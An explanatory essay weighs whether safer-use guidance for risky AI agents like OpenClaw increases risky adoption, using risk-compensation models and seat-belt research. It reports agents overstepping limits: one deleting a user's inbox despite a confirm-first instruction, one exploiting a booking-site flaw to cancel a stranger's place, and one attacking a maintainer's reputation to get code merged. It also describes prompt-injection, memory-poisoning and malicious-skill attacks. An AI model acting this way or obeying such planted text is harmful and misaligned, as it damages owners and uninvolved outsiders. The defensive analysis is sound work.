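# Does publishing safer-use guidance for risky AI agents increase risky adoption?

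## What is safer-use guidance for AI agents, and how could it backfire?

Safer-use guidance is published advice on how to lower the risk of running an AI agent that the adviser considers risky. Companies, governments and security researchers write it, often alongside a warning not to run the agent at all. In February 2026, for instance, Microsoft published a post about OpenClaw, a free AI agent that was turning up quickly in company pilot projects. Microsoft wrote that OpenClaw is "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation", but described a "minimum safe operating posture" for organisations that meant to try it anyway. It advised them to run the agent on a separate computer or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), create accounts used only by the agent, keep sensitive data away from it, check its saved instructions for tampering, and expect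 to wipe and rebuild the installation regularly.

A post like this probably prevents some harm among people who had already decided to run OpenClaw. It may also persuade a hesitant reader to try it, or make a user confident enough in the virtual machine to give the agent more access. No study appears to have measured how published guidance changes the number of people who run AI agents.

### AI agents and OpenClaw

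An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses tools to carry out tasks. These tools may include a browser, an email account, the files on a computer, or the shell, which lets a user control the operating system by typing commands. With access to an email account, for example, an agent can send a message that a chatbot could only draft for the user to send.

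The AI agent OpenClaw began as a hobby project by the programmer Peter Steinberger, who released it in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. People use it to compile research, draft reports, coordinate schedules and answer customer enquiries, according to *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). An outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, does the reasoning, and OpenClaw may send it the user's messages, files and emails. Users extend the agent with "skills", files of instructions and code, many of which come from a public registry called ClawHub.

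OpenClaw is most useful when it can reach a person's whole digital life, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). Shea-Blymyer, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), said that wider access makes such systems both more interesting and more dangerous. Unless the user turns on isolation, the agent inherits the privileges of the account that installed it and can open any file the user can, including stored passwords and keys. Isolation was still off by default in version 2.0, released in August 2026, TechSpot reported. By default, the agent also runs commands on the user's machine without asking for approval. The developers describe this choice as intentional on OpenClaw's security page, in a copy from May 2026, and acknowledge there that no "perfectly secure" setup exists. Someone who installs OpenClaw without reading any advice therefore gets one of the riskier configurations,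 which good advice could make much safer.

### What makes a deployment risky

Much of the danger comes from prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions placed in text it reads. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything a language model receives, whether from its user or from a stranger's web page, ends up in one sequence of text, and that models do not reliably distinguish the user's text from the stranger's. Suppose a user asks an agent to go through the morning's email, and one message, from an attacker, asks the assistant to forward all password-reset emails to an outside address and then delete them. The agent may well do it, and the attacker needs only the user's email address to try.

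The damage an attacker can do depends on what the agent can access. Anyone who takes control of an agent also gets its credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to act for its owner. Attackers can also take control without prompt injection. Krebs on Security reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Through a misconfigured page, an outsider could copy every credential, read months of private messages and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name.

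Skills give attackers another way in, because installing one means running a stranger's code with the agent's privileges. IMDA noted that the security company Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and 824 on 16 February. Some attackers had offered what looked like a YouTube downloader but was a program that steals data from Apple computers. Attackers can also exploit the agent's long-term memory. IMDA gives the example of two planted instructions. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the second is to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but together they make the agent send the company's figures to the attacker, possibly weeks after they were planted.

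Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak its owner's private data to anyone who can get it to read their text, and removing any one of them blocks that kind of theft. He advised people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination. That advice is hard to follow with a personal assistant, because an ordinary email account supplies all three.

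The trifecta describes theft, but agents also do damage without an attacker. Krebs on Security recounted that in late February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it quickly delete her email inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

### Sandboxes and permission prompts

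Most safer-use guidance relies on two devices. The first is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach. The separate computer Microsoft recommends is a crude but fairly strong sandbox. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the notes to a talk for programmers, Willison (2025) called control over files the easy part and control over network connections the hard part. Network control matters more for preventing data theft, because stolen data has to leave the sandbox somehow. IMDA warns that containers, a common lightweight form of sandbox, share parts of the host's operating system and that software can escape from them. A sandbox also doesn't protect real accounts that the agent can use from inside it. An agent with its owner's email login can empty the inbox from a virtual machine as easily as from a laptop, which is why Microsoft also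 asks for separate accounts.

A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent carries it out. The software around the model holds the command back until the user answers. Yue's instruction to confirm was weaker because it was a sentence in the conversation that the model could fail to follow. But a permission prompt still depends on the user paying attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, but Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without looking.

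### Advice, safeguards and bans

Abstinence advice tells people only to avoid or block the risky thing, with no instructions for those who go ahead. Conditional advice has the form "do not do this, but if you do, take these precautions". Microsoft's post is conditional advice, and so is the warning in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* that developers should switch off permission prompts only in isolated environments. Official guides vary considerably in how firmly they tell people not to go ahead.

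The same adviser may give both kinds of advice. In June 2025 Willison told users to avoid the lethal trifecta. On one slide in the October talk, he told programmers always to run Claude Code without permission prompts, and on another he told them never to. Only the first slide got a cheer. He closed by telling the audience to "live dangerously" in a sandbox. This was plainly part safety instruction and part encouragement, and a listener could take it as either.

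Advice reduces risk only if people find it, understand it and keep following it. The share of users who do so is the compliance rate. A built-in safeguard depends less on what users do. Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most of Anthropic's plans since August 2026, automatically checks each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous, whether or not the user has read any guidance. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode falls between advice and a built-in safeguard. It restricts the outbound connections through which ChatGPT could leak data, and Willison approved of it because the restriction does not rely on another AI model's judgement. But OpenAI does not intend it for everyone, so someone still has to choose to use it.

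A rule or ban forbids use and is backed by a penalty or a technical block, as when Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw in state agencies in March 2026. Safer-use guidance differs from both rules and safety devices, which limits how far evidence from other fields applies to it. Evidence about a seat-belt law, for example, covers a device and a legal duty together, so it applies only loosely to a web page of tips.

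### Harm reduction, risk compensation and moral hazard

Harm reduction is the policy of making a risky activity less harmful for people who will do it anyway. The term comes from drug policy, where a movement of that name emerged in the 1980s. *The Psychology of Harm Reduction* (1997), published by the RAND Corporation, lists needle exchange and "safe use" education among its methods. Supporters of harm reduction can still prefer that people not use drugs. The review *Harm reduction* describes an approach that keeps abstinence as the ideal but accepts lesser improvements.

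The psychologist Robert MacCoun's article *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) distinguishes between reducing the number of people who engage in an activity, how much each person does it, and the damage it causes when it happens. For agents, that would mean fewer installations, fewer or narrower tasks per installation, and smaller losses when something goes wrong. A policy can pursue all three aims, but it can also advance one while setting back another, so MacCoun (1996), in *Psychology of Harm Reduction*, treated average harm per use and total harm as separate targets. Safer-use guidance aims to reduce the average harm per use, and whether it also reduces total harm depends on how the amount of use changes.

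Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. It is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster in a safer car. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* describes how some people feared during the pandemic that face masks would give a false sense of security and so weaken hand-washing and distancing. Accounts of risk compensation often assume that each person has a target level of risk and drifts back to it, but *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* treats that assumption separately, as risk homeostasis. Better protection adds little lasting safety if people return to a fixed level of perceived risk, but most of its benefit may survive if they only relax somewhat.

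Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Writers sometimes treat it as a synonym for risk compensation, as *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* does, but the two have different causes. A freelancer who gives an agent wider access because it now runs in a sandbox is compensating for lower risk. An employee who runs an agent carelessly on the company's credentials, knowing that the IT department will clean up, is showing moral hazard and may not feel the agent is any safer. Telling the freelancer frankly what the sandbox fails to stop might restrain them, but the employee would need to bear more of the loss to become more careful.

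### Four routes from advice to harm

Guidance can change total harm by making practices safer, changing how careful existing users are, attracting new users, and changing what agents do to outsiders.

Safer-use guidance is meant to get people to run agents more safely. For example, someone who would have run OpenClaw on a work laptop might instead run it on a spare machine with a throwaway account, where an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can steal little. Many users could still make changes like this. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on personal devices with no isolation.

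Guidance may also change how much existing users use an agent, or how carefully. This intensity effect can reduce or increase risk. Microsoft's instruction to assume that compromise is possible might frighten a user into disconnecting a bank account. Another user, reassured by the sandbox, might connect two more accounts and stop checking the logs. Some guidance even encourages users to expand access over time. OpenClaw's developers tell them to start with the smallest access that works, "then widen it as you gain confidence". A few weeks without trouble are weak grounds for confidence, since they may only mean that nobody has attacked yet.

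The take-up effect is the change in how many people or organisations run an agent at all. A guide can increase take-up by saving newcomers hours of work and giving employees something to show a doubtful manager. IMDA presents its advice as support for "safe and responsible experimentation", which is more encouraging than Microsoft's wording. Even a newcomer who follows every step adds some risk, and one who follows half the steps adds more. A guide could also reduce take-up if readers see the list of precautions and decide that the agent is not worth the trouble.

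Agents can harm outsiders, people who never chose to run the agent. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking site and used it to cancel a stranger's place on a waiting list, moving its owner from fourth to third. In February an apparent OpenClaw bot had published an attack on an open-source maintainer's reputation, seemingly to get its code accepted, although Willison (2026) noted doubts about how far the bot had acted on its own. Running either agent in a virtual machine would have protected its owner's files but not the stranger or the maintainer. Requiring human approval before an agent contacts anyone, which IMDA also recommends, would have been more likely to protect them. If guidance mostly protects owners while attracting new ones, outsiders can end up worse off even when each owner is safer.

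### The case for publishing and the case against

Much of the disagreement is about how many readers would have run the agent without the guide. Those who favour publishing think nearly all of them would have. O'Reilly argues that the economics of agents make wide adoption inevitable, and Seri, of the company Zafran Security, told Fortune that there is little chance of squashing users' curiosity. The French trade publication LeMagIT makes the same assumption in *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a guide for heads of security whose staff may adopt OpenClaw with or without permission. On this view, withholding guidance prevents very little use and leaves people with the default settings.

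The argument against publishing guidance is that readers take advice as approval. Instructions from Microsoft or a government agency suggest that a competent person can run the agent safely, even if they open with a warning, and readers may remember the instructions better than the warning. Opponents of harm reduction in drug policy have long made the same complaint, that it "sends the wrong message". The worry is stronger for agents because the precautions are technical and incomplete. A hesitant reader may take the guide as permission, skip the difficult steps about network access and credentials, and run an agent they would not have installed if told plainly "do not install this".

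## When does advice that makes each use safer raise total harm?

Advice that makes each use of an agent safer still raises total harm if use grows by more than enough to cancel the gain. Total harm over a year is the product of four quantities:

harm = users × use per user × chance of an incident per use × loss per incident

People who write safer-use guidance try to shrink the last two. The take-up effect changes the number of users, and the intensity effect can change any of the other three.

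Total harm can rise even as each use becomes safer. On American roads, deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, according to LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook. Yet 36,650 people died in 2018, slightly more than the 36,254 in 1994, because Americans were driving many more miles. We can't tell from these figures alone whether safer cars caused the extra driving.

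### Break-even growth

Suppose that a share c of users follow a guide, and that following it cuts a user's risk by a fraction e. The followers now run 1 − e of their old risk and everyone else runs all of it, so average risk is c(1 − e) + (1 − c) of what it was, which simplifies to 1 − ce. If the number of users then grows by a fraction g, total harm changes by the factor (1 + g)(1 − ce). Setting that equal to 1 gives the break-even growth, the rise in the number of users at which the advice stops reducing total harm:

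g = ce / (1 − ce)

This assumes that use per user and loss per incident don't change, and that newcomers are as likely to follow the guide as existing users.

In an invented population of 10,000 users, 4% have an incident each year, which makes 400 incidents. If 30% of users follow a guide that cuts their risk by 80%, incidents fall by 24%, to 304. The number of users would then have to grow by about 32% to bring incidents back to 400, which is the break-even growth. If only 10% follow a guide that halves their risk, incidents fall to 380 and break-even growth is about 5%.

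The stronger guide prevents 96 incidents. How many newcomers it takes to cancel that gain depends on whether they follow the guide. It takes 2,400 if they all ignore it, because they have incidents at the old rate of 4%, and 12,000 if they all follow it, because their rate is 0.8%.

| Invented case | Incidents after the advice | Break-even growth | Newcomers who cancel the gain if all ignore the advice | Newcomers who cancel the gain if all follow it |
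|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% follow, risk cut by 80% | 304 | 32% | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| 10% follow, risk cut by 50% | 380 | 5% | 500 | 1,000 |

The formula uses only the product of c and e, so a perfect precaution that a tenth of users adopt does less good than one that cuts risk by 40% and is adopted by half of them. The formula also overstates the guide's benefit if the people who follow it were already careful. Suppose the 3,000 followers in the stronger case had an incident rate of 2% to begin with, and the other users had a rate high enough to bring the total to 400. The guide would then prevent 48 incidents instead of 96.

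Changes in behaviour can cancel the benefit even if the guide attracts no new users. In the stronger case, the 7,000 people who don't follow the guide still have 280 incidents a year. If they skim it, feel reassured and become careless enough to have 34% more incidents, the benefit is gone. With the weaker guide, a rise of less than 6% among the non-followers would be enough. Small increases also compound. If there were 10% more users, and each used the agent 10% more and lost 10% more per incident, total harm would rise by a third, slightly more than enough to cancel the stronger guide's benefit.

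However, if somebody reads a good guide to OpenClaw and switches to it from a riskier agent, OpenClaw's user count grows but total harm may fall. The relevant figure is therefore the growth in the number of people running any agent of this kind.

### Peltzman's driver

The arithmetic doesn't determine how people will respond to better protection. In 1975 Peltzman argued that a driver chooses how hard to drive much as a worker chooses between leisure and income. As he put it, "More speed, thrills, etc., can be obtained only by forgoing some safety." On his account, a seat belt reduces the safety a driver gives up for each extra bit of speed, so the driver goes faster.

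LibreTexts models this with a driver whose intensity (speed, overtaking, rolling through stop signs and so on) equals the car's safety features multiplied by the accident risk the driver accepts. The driver's satisfaction is intensity multiplied by the chance of not having an accident. With safety features set at 1, the best choice is an intensity of 0.5 and an accident risk of 50%, which the textbook makes unrealistically high to keep the graphs easy to read. If safety features double, driving the same way would cut the risk to 25%, but the driver doubles the intensity and the risk stays at 50%.

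Satisfaction equals (1 − risk) × risk × safety features. Safety features only scale the whole expression up or down, so the risk that maximises it is one half whatever the car. A safer car gives the driver more speed for the same risk, which tempts the driver to accept more risk. It also leaves the driver better off overall, and the driver may take part of that gain as extra safety. These two effects cancel exactly only because of the preferences chosen for the example, and LibreTexts concludes that only data can settle the size of the offset.

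The economist David Henderson, writing at Econlib, compared Peltzman's effect to the law of demand. When the price of something falls, people buy more of it, but they don't necessarily spend more on it in total. Similarly, making an agent less risky to use can increase its use without increasing total risk. Total risk rises only if use grows by a larger factor than risk per use falls. If a guide halves the risk per task, a user who responds by giving the agent 50% more tasks ends up with three quarters of the original risk. Doubling the tasks fully offsets the reduction, and tripling them raises total risk to 50% above its original level.

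Increased use usually offsets only part of the safety gain, mostly because risk is rarely the only thing that discourages use. Fuel costs and fines also discourage drivers from speeding. People who run agents pay for the language model, spend hours on setup, and have only so many tasks worth handing over. If risk makes up half of what discourages someone from using an agent, halving the risk reduces the total discouragement by only a quarter, so use would have to respond very strongly to double and cancel the safety gain.

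Peltzman's crash data suggested an almost complete offset, but other researchers have challenged that result. In the Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he said his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the effect in particular cases. Henderson recalled that when his daughter, then about seven, asked to undo her seat belt to reach a book, he let her and slowed from 65 to 70 miles an hour down to 55.

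### Wilde's thermostat

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), the psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman's. He held that the accident rate ultimately depends on "one factor only, the target level of risk" in the population. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, compares this to a thermostat. People compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. Similarly, a house with its thermostat set to 20 degrees will average 20 degrees even with a better heater, until someone changes the setting.

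The encyclopaedia's example is a cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked and is otherwise identical to the ordinary kind. If fear for their health was all that held smokers back, they smoke twice as many, and each smoker's risk is what it was. But fewer smokers now quit and more non-smokers start, so deaths from smoking rise. In terms of the harm formula, the intensity effect has already used up the whole gain, and break-even growth is zero. Any newcomer at all makes things worse. (Wilde's theory then has people giving up other, less appealing risks, so that deaths from unhealthy habits as a whole stay about level. Nothing comparable seems likely to protect the victims of a hijacked agent.)

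Part of Wilde's evidence came from countries that switched the side of the road on which people drive. Wilde, Robertson and Pless, in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, describe drivers who were extra cautious at first and had fewer accidents, until they found that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought. That fits the idea that people keep risk at a fixed target, but it also fits ordinary learning by people with no such target, who overestimated a danger and then corrected the mistake. To support homeostasis in particular, accident rates would have to return reliably to their old levels after many different measures that really did make driving safer.

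Even if Wilde is right about drivers, users of AI agents can't judge their risk well. At the invented incident rate of 4% a year, more than four users in five would go five years without an incident. Data theft may also leave no sign. The ILO Encyclopaedia acknowledges that actual risk can stay above or below the target when people consistently misjudge it. A guide could therefore reduce harm for years if users don't notice how much safer they are, or increase it for years if they overestimate their safety.

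Wilde's theory also leaves more room for guidance to help than the cigarette example suggests. The encyclopaedia lists making safe behaviour less burdensome as one way to lower people's target level of risk. A page that only explains how dangerous agents are does little to reduce that burden. A ready-made isolated setup that takes five minutes to install might reduce it considerably, because it removes much of the reason for running the agent unprotected.

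### A model in which protection backfires

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell described a model in which more safety work can make a disaster more likely, even though the AI lab making the decisions is rational and knows the risks. The lab chooses C, which is how capable a system it deploys or how widely it deploys it. S is the amount of safety work other people have already done. The probability that the system causes no catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is exp(−C/S). This probability is 1 if the lab deploys nothing, and it falls as C rises, but more slowly when S is large.

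If all goes well, the lab's payoff is C + k. In a catastrophe it is zero. The constant k therefore measures how much better the lab considers life without AI to be than the catastrophe. The lab picks C to maximise its expected payoff:

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Raising C slightly increases the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) per unit of C and reduces the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. If S exceeds k, the lab does best where the two rates are equal, at C = S − k, and its chance of survival there is exp(−1 + k/S). Otherwise, it does best to deploy nothing, and survival is certain.

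When k is positive, the chance of survival falls as S rises. For example, if k is 1 and S is 2, the lab sets C at 1 and the chance of survival is 0.61. If S is 4, the lab sets C at 3 and the chance is 0.47. The extra safety work halves the danger of each unit of C, but the lab triples C because its best choice keeps C + k equal to S. Doubling S therefore doubles C + k, and since k doesn't grow, C has to more than double.

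If k is zero, doubling S exactly doubles C and survival stays at 0.37, so the safety gain is fully offset, as in the textbook's model of driving. Safety work raises survival only if k is negative, which means the lab thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe. Most people would presumably put k above zero, so in this version of the model safety work normally lowers survival.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the benefits of taking more risk have no limit. Trammell's own counterexample is aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be hardly any crashes, so early improvements in safety must have increased the number of accidents. Later improvements made each flight far safer with little offsetting increase in risk-taking, because an airline has little to gain from flying recklessly. A cap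 on C reproduces this pattern. If the lab in the example gains nothing from raising C above 3, survival still falls from 0.61 to 0.47 as S goes from 2 to 4, but it recovers to 0.69 at an S of 8 and reaches 0.83 at 16.

Mistakes about protection can matter more than protection itself. If S stays at 2 but the lab believes it has risen to 4, the lab sets C at 3 and survival drops to 0.22. If S does rise to 4 and the lab doesn't notice, it leaves C at 1 and survival climbs to 0.78. Trammell therefore recommends safety work whose benefits people underestimate, other things equal. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call overestimating the benefits the "false sense of security problem". They suggest it can arise when a measure deals with some of a system's risks and the people deciding whether to deploy the system don't see that others remain. Someone who puts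 an agent in a virtual machine and then logs it into their real email account fits this description.

### What carries over from labs to users

A person deciding how much to use an AI agent faces a choice somewhat like the lab's. Here C is the amount of access and work they give the agent, S is the protection they get from guides and tools, and k is how much better off they would be without the agent than after a bad incident. People who manage well without an agent and have a lot to lose have a high k. In the model, they don't use an agent until S exceeds k. If S rises from 2 to 4, a person with a k of 3 goes from no use to a C of 1, and their chance of avoiding an incident drops from 1 to 0.78. In the same equation, more protection therefore leads cautious people to start using agents (a take-up effect) and existing users to give their agents more access and work (an intensity effect).

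The comparison is loose in other respects. Trammell's lab gets one choice and can lose everything, whereas a user who loses a mailbox can recover and cut back. Users also give an agent access in discrete steps, one account at a time. The limit on C is probably the most important difference. Someone who installed OpenClaw with default settings on their main laptop has already exposed every file they can open and has little left to add, so advice to isolate the agent should produce very little offset. The same advice may also reach a company that has kept agents out mainly because it fears the risk, and there the offset could be large.

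Risk compensation can occur only where people were holding back because of the risk, and Trammell thought in 2024 that AI labs were not showing much restraint. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of a related model, similarly suggests in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are *not* safety-conscious. Such companies already push performance as far as they practically can, so they can't respond to better safety by pushing further.

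The offset is hard to see because it can come later than the benefit. Users can adopt a precaution the day they read about it, but they may use the agent for months without trouble before they widen its access or tell a colleague to install it. A count of incidents one month after a guide appears would therefore capture most of the benefit and miss much of the offset.

### Rivals and outsiders

The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors built the model behind that web app. In it, competing companies each trade safety against performance. A breakthrough that makes a given level of performance safer also lets a company take more risk to beat its rivals, and the added risk can cancel the whole benefit. Modeling Cooperation nevertheless considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would raise total risk. In its model, that happens only if the improvement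 works equally at every level of performance and the winner is determined by a particular formula.

The apparent conflict with Trammell, who gets the same result from a single lab with no rival, comes largely from the models' different assumptions. Trammell's lab can gain without limit from taking more risk, and his perverse result fades when he removes that feature. He too expects the offset to be only partial in most real cases. The remaining disagreement is about how often decision-makers are far enough from the limit for the offset to exceed the safety gain, which neither model can settle without data.

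Competition can also make modest help worse than generous help. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. If safety becomes sufficiently harder to achieve as performance rises, making computing power slightly cheaper for one of two developers reduces overall safety, because that developer uses the discount to race. A large enough subsidy increases overall safety, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can afford to spend on safety. The model fixes the number of competitors, so it cannot show whether help increases take-up, which may be the larger worry with published guidance.

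In other models, competitors can stay out. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that when two states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster and can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. These results are more relevant to firms that adopt agents because their competitors have, and don't apply directly to someone sorting their email with OpenClaw.

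Advice that makes each use safer can raise total harm even without a rival, if someone other than the user bears part of the loss. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which an AI system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for society to benefit. A business deciding whether to use an agent could face a similar situation. Suppose an agent would save a firm $10,000 a year but, without precautions, would cost the firm and its customers $15,000 each in expected annual losses. The firm doesn't use it. A guide that halves the risk reduces each expected loss to $7,500, so the firm starts using the agent and comes out $2,500 ahead, while its customers lose $7,500. If a better guide cut the risk by 80%, each side would lose $3,000. The firm's saving would then exceed the combined loss of $6,000, but its customers would still be worse off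 than if it had never used the agent.

Making each use even safer can prevent the rise in total harm. So can making the firm pay for its customers' losses, because the halved risk would then cost it $15,000 and it would not adopt the agent. Guest and colleagues propose measures with a similar purpose for developers, including licences that regulators could refuse when a deployment poses more risk than society will accept.

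### Harm and welfare

People who use an agent more also benefit more from it, which the harm formula leaves out. Henderson made this point to Peltzman when Peltzman first presented his results at a workshop. He argued that driving harder saves time, so a count of deaths and injuries doesn't capture all the costs and benefits. Peltzman was asking a different question, whether the regulations had met their goal of reducing deaths. In Trammell's example, the lab is better off by its own measure, because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 even as its chance of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47.

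The same could be true of a freelancer who reads an accurate guide, understands what the sandbox fails to stop, and decides that an agent with calendar access is worth the danger. Total harm has gone up, but it is hard to see what the adviser did wrong. This defence fails if the guide misled the freelancer. In the model, a decision-maker who wrongly believes that S has doubled from 2 to 4 has an expected payoff of 0.89, down from 1.21 before the advice.

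It also fails for outsiders, who get none of the benefit and had no say, so their losses should be counted separately. In the earlier invented example, 30% of users follow the guide. If it cuts followers' risk to themselves by 80% but their risk to other people by only 20%, and the number of users grows by 15%, harm to owners falls by about 13% while harm to outsiders rises by about 8%. Total harm to outsiders increases once the number of users grows by more than about 6%.

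## Do seat belts and helmets make people take more risk?

Most people seem to take little extra risk, and possibly none, when they wear a seat belt or bicycle helmet. Racing drivers crash more often when their cars become safer, but the extra crashes appear to cancel only part of the benefit. Researchers have disagreed about this since the 1970s, largely because people who choose protection differ from people who don't, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of a belt or helmet from the character of the person wearing it.

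### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Econlib lists these as the rules Peltzman studied in 1975. Peltzman related trends in published death figures to economic and other variables, and concluded that extra deaths outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them, according to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). The result he stated most confidently, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

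A study like this infers drivers' behavior from deaths instead of observing it. It estimates how many people would have died without the rules, and if the rules seem to have saved fewer lives than expected, it treats the shortfall as a sign of riskier driving. If the estimate is wrong, the study can't distinguish the error from riskier driving. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, was more cautious about drivers' behavior, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

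Critics disputed Peltzman's estimate. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for trends over time and found them unstable. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and omitted important factors, and that his conclusions about young drivers didn't match their accident record. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found that the safety rules appeared to have saved many lives, with little or no offset.

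### Deaths outside the car

If seat belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so the lives they save can't hide this increase. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), applied this test to the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Every state except New Hampshire introduced a general belt law in that period. Cohen and Einav also had data on how many people wore belts, mostly from observers at junctions, whereas many earlier researchers knew only whether a law existed.

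People are more likely to buckle up where or when driving is dangerous, though, so places with more belt use can have more deaths even if belts work. To account for this, Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states, such as bad weather or bad roads. They then looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. The timing of the laws depended mostly on politics, such as whether a legislature had room on its agenda that year, so those changes should have little to do with how dangerous the roads were.

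The table gives the estimated change in deaths per mile driven when belt use is 10% higher.

| Comparison made by Cohen and Einav | People in cars | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Between states as well as over time | 1.1% more deaths | 1.6% more deaths |
| Each state with itself over time | 0.5% fewer | 1.2% fewer |
| Only changes in belt use caused by laws | 1.3% fewer | 0.4% fewer (not distinguishable from zero) |

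Nobody believes that seat belts increase deaths among the people who wear them, which is what the top row means if taken literally. So there is no good reason to believe the figure beside it, which looks like evidence of reckless driving. Cohen and Einav think this bias probably explains why some earlier researchers, including Garbacz in his later work, found more deaths where more people wore belts.

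The final estimate for people outside cars has a wide margin of error. Going by the paper's standard errors, the data are compatible with anything from about 3% fewer deaths to 2% more when belt use rises by 10%. Roughly 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 people outside them died each year, so even a 2% increase would mean about 100 extra deaths outside cars, compared with more than 450 fewer deaths inside them. Belts could have made drivers slightly more dangerous to pedestrians without Cohen and Einav detecting it, but probably not dangerous enough to undo the benefit.

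One of their results does point towards compensation. In one version of the analysis, laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with about 9% more deaths among people outside cars. The effect disappeared when they measured deaths in absolute rather than percentage terms. They didn't explain the effect, but they doubted that compensation was the cause, since belt use itself was not associated with more of these deaths.

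Cohen and Einav also found that belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official figure was 5,536. They traced the gap to the official estimate, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes rather than roadside observations, and not to the careless driving that Peltzman blamed. Disappointing results from a guide for AI agents could also have causes other than careless use, such as an inflated estimate of how many people follow the guide.

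Later data have supported their main finding. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, by Anderson and colleagues (2023), reproduced the original estimates, then added data from 1998 to 2019 and used newer statistical methods. According to FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, the updated analysis estimates that the stricter kind of belt law cuts deaths among people in cars by 5 to 9%. That figure already accounts for any extra occupant deaths caused by belted drivers taking more risk.

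### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing allows a much better controlled comparison than public roads. Russell Sobel said in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that he and Todd Nesbit could test how the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather, responded to safer cars. NASCAR, the main American stock-car organisation, makes safety equipment compulsory, so researchers don't have to account for which drivers chose to wear it.

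*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used NASCAR race and accident records, which covered 1972 to 1993 according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). As cars became safer, drivers had more accidents. They were still less likely to be hurt, according to the summary in The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*

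A later study by Andrew Maness, covering 662 races from 1994 to 2013, found that a 10% improvement in driver safety made competitors up to 3.8% more reckless, according to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). At the 3.8% figure, if a driver's danger rises in proportion to recklessness, the driver ends up with about 93% of the original risk (0.90 × 1.038). The added recklessness offsets more than a third of the improvement, but the driver is still safer than before.

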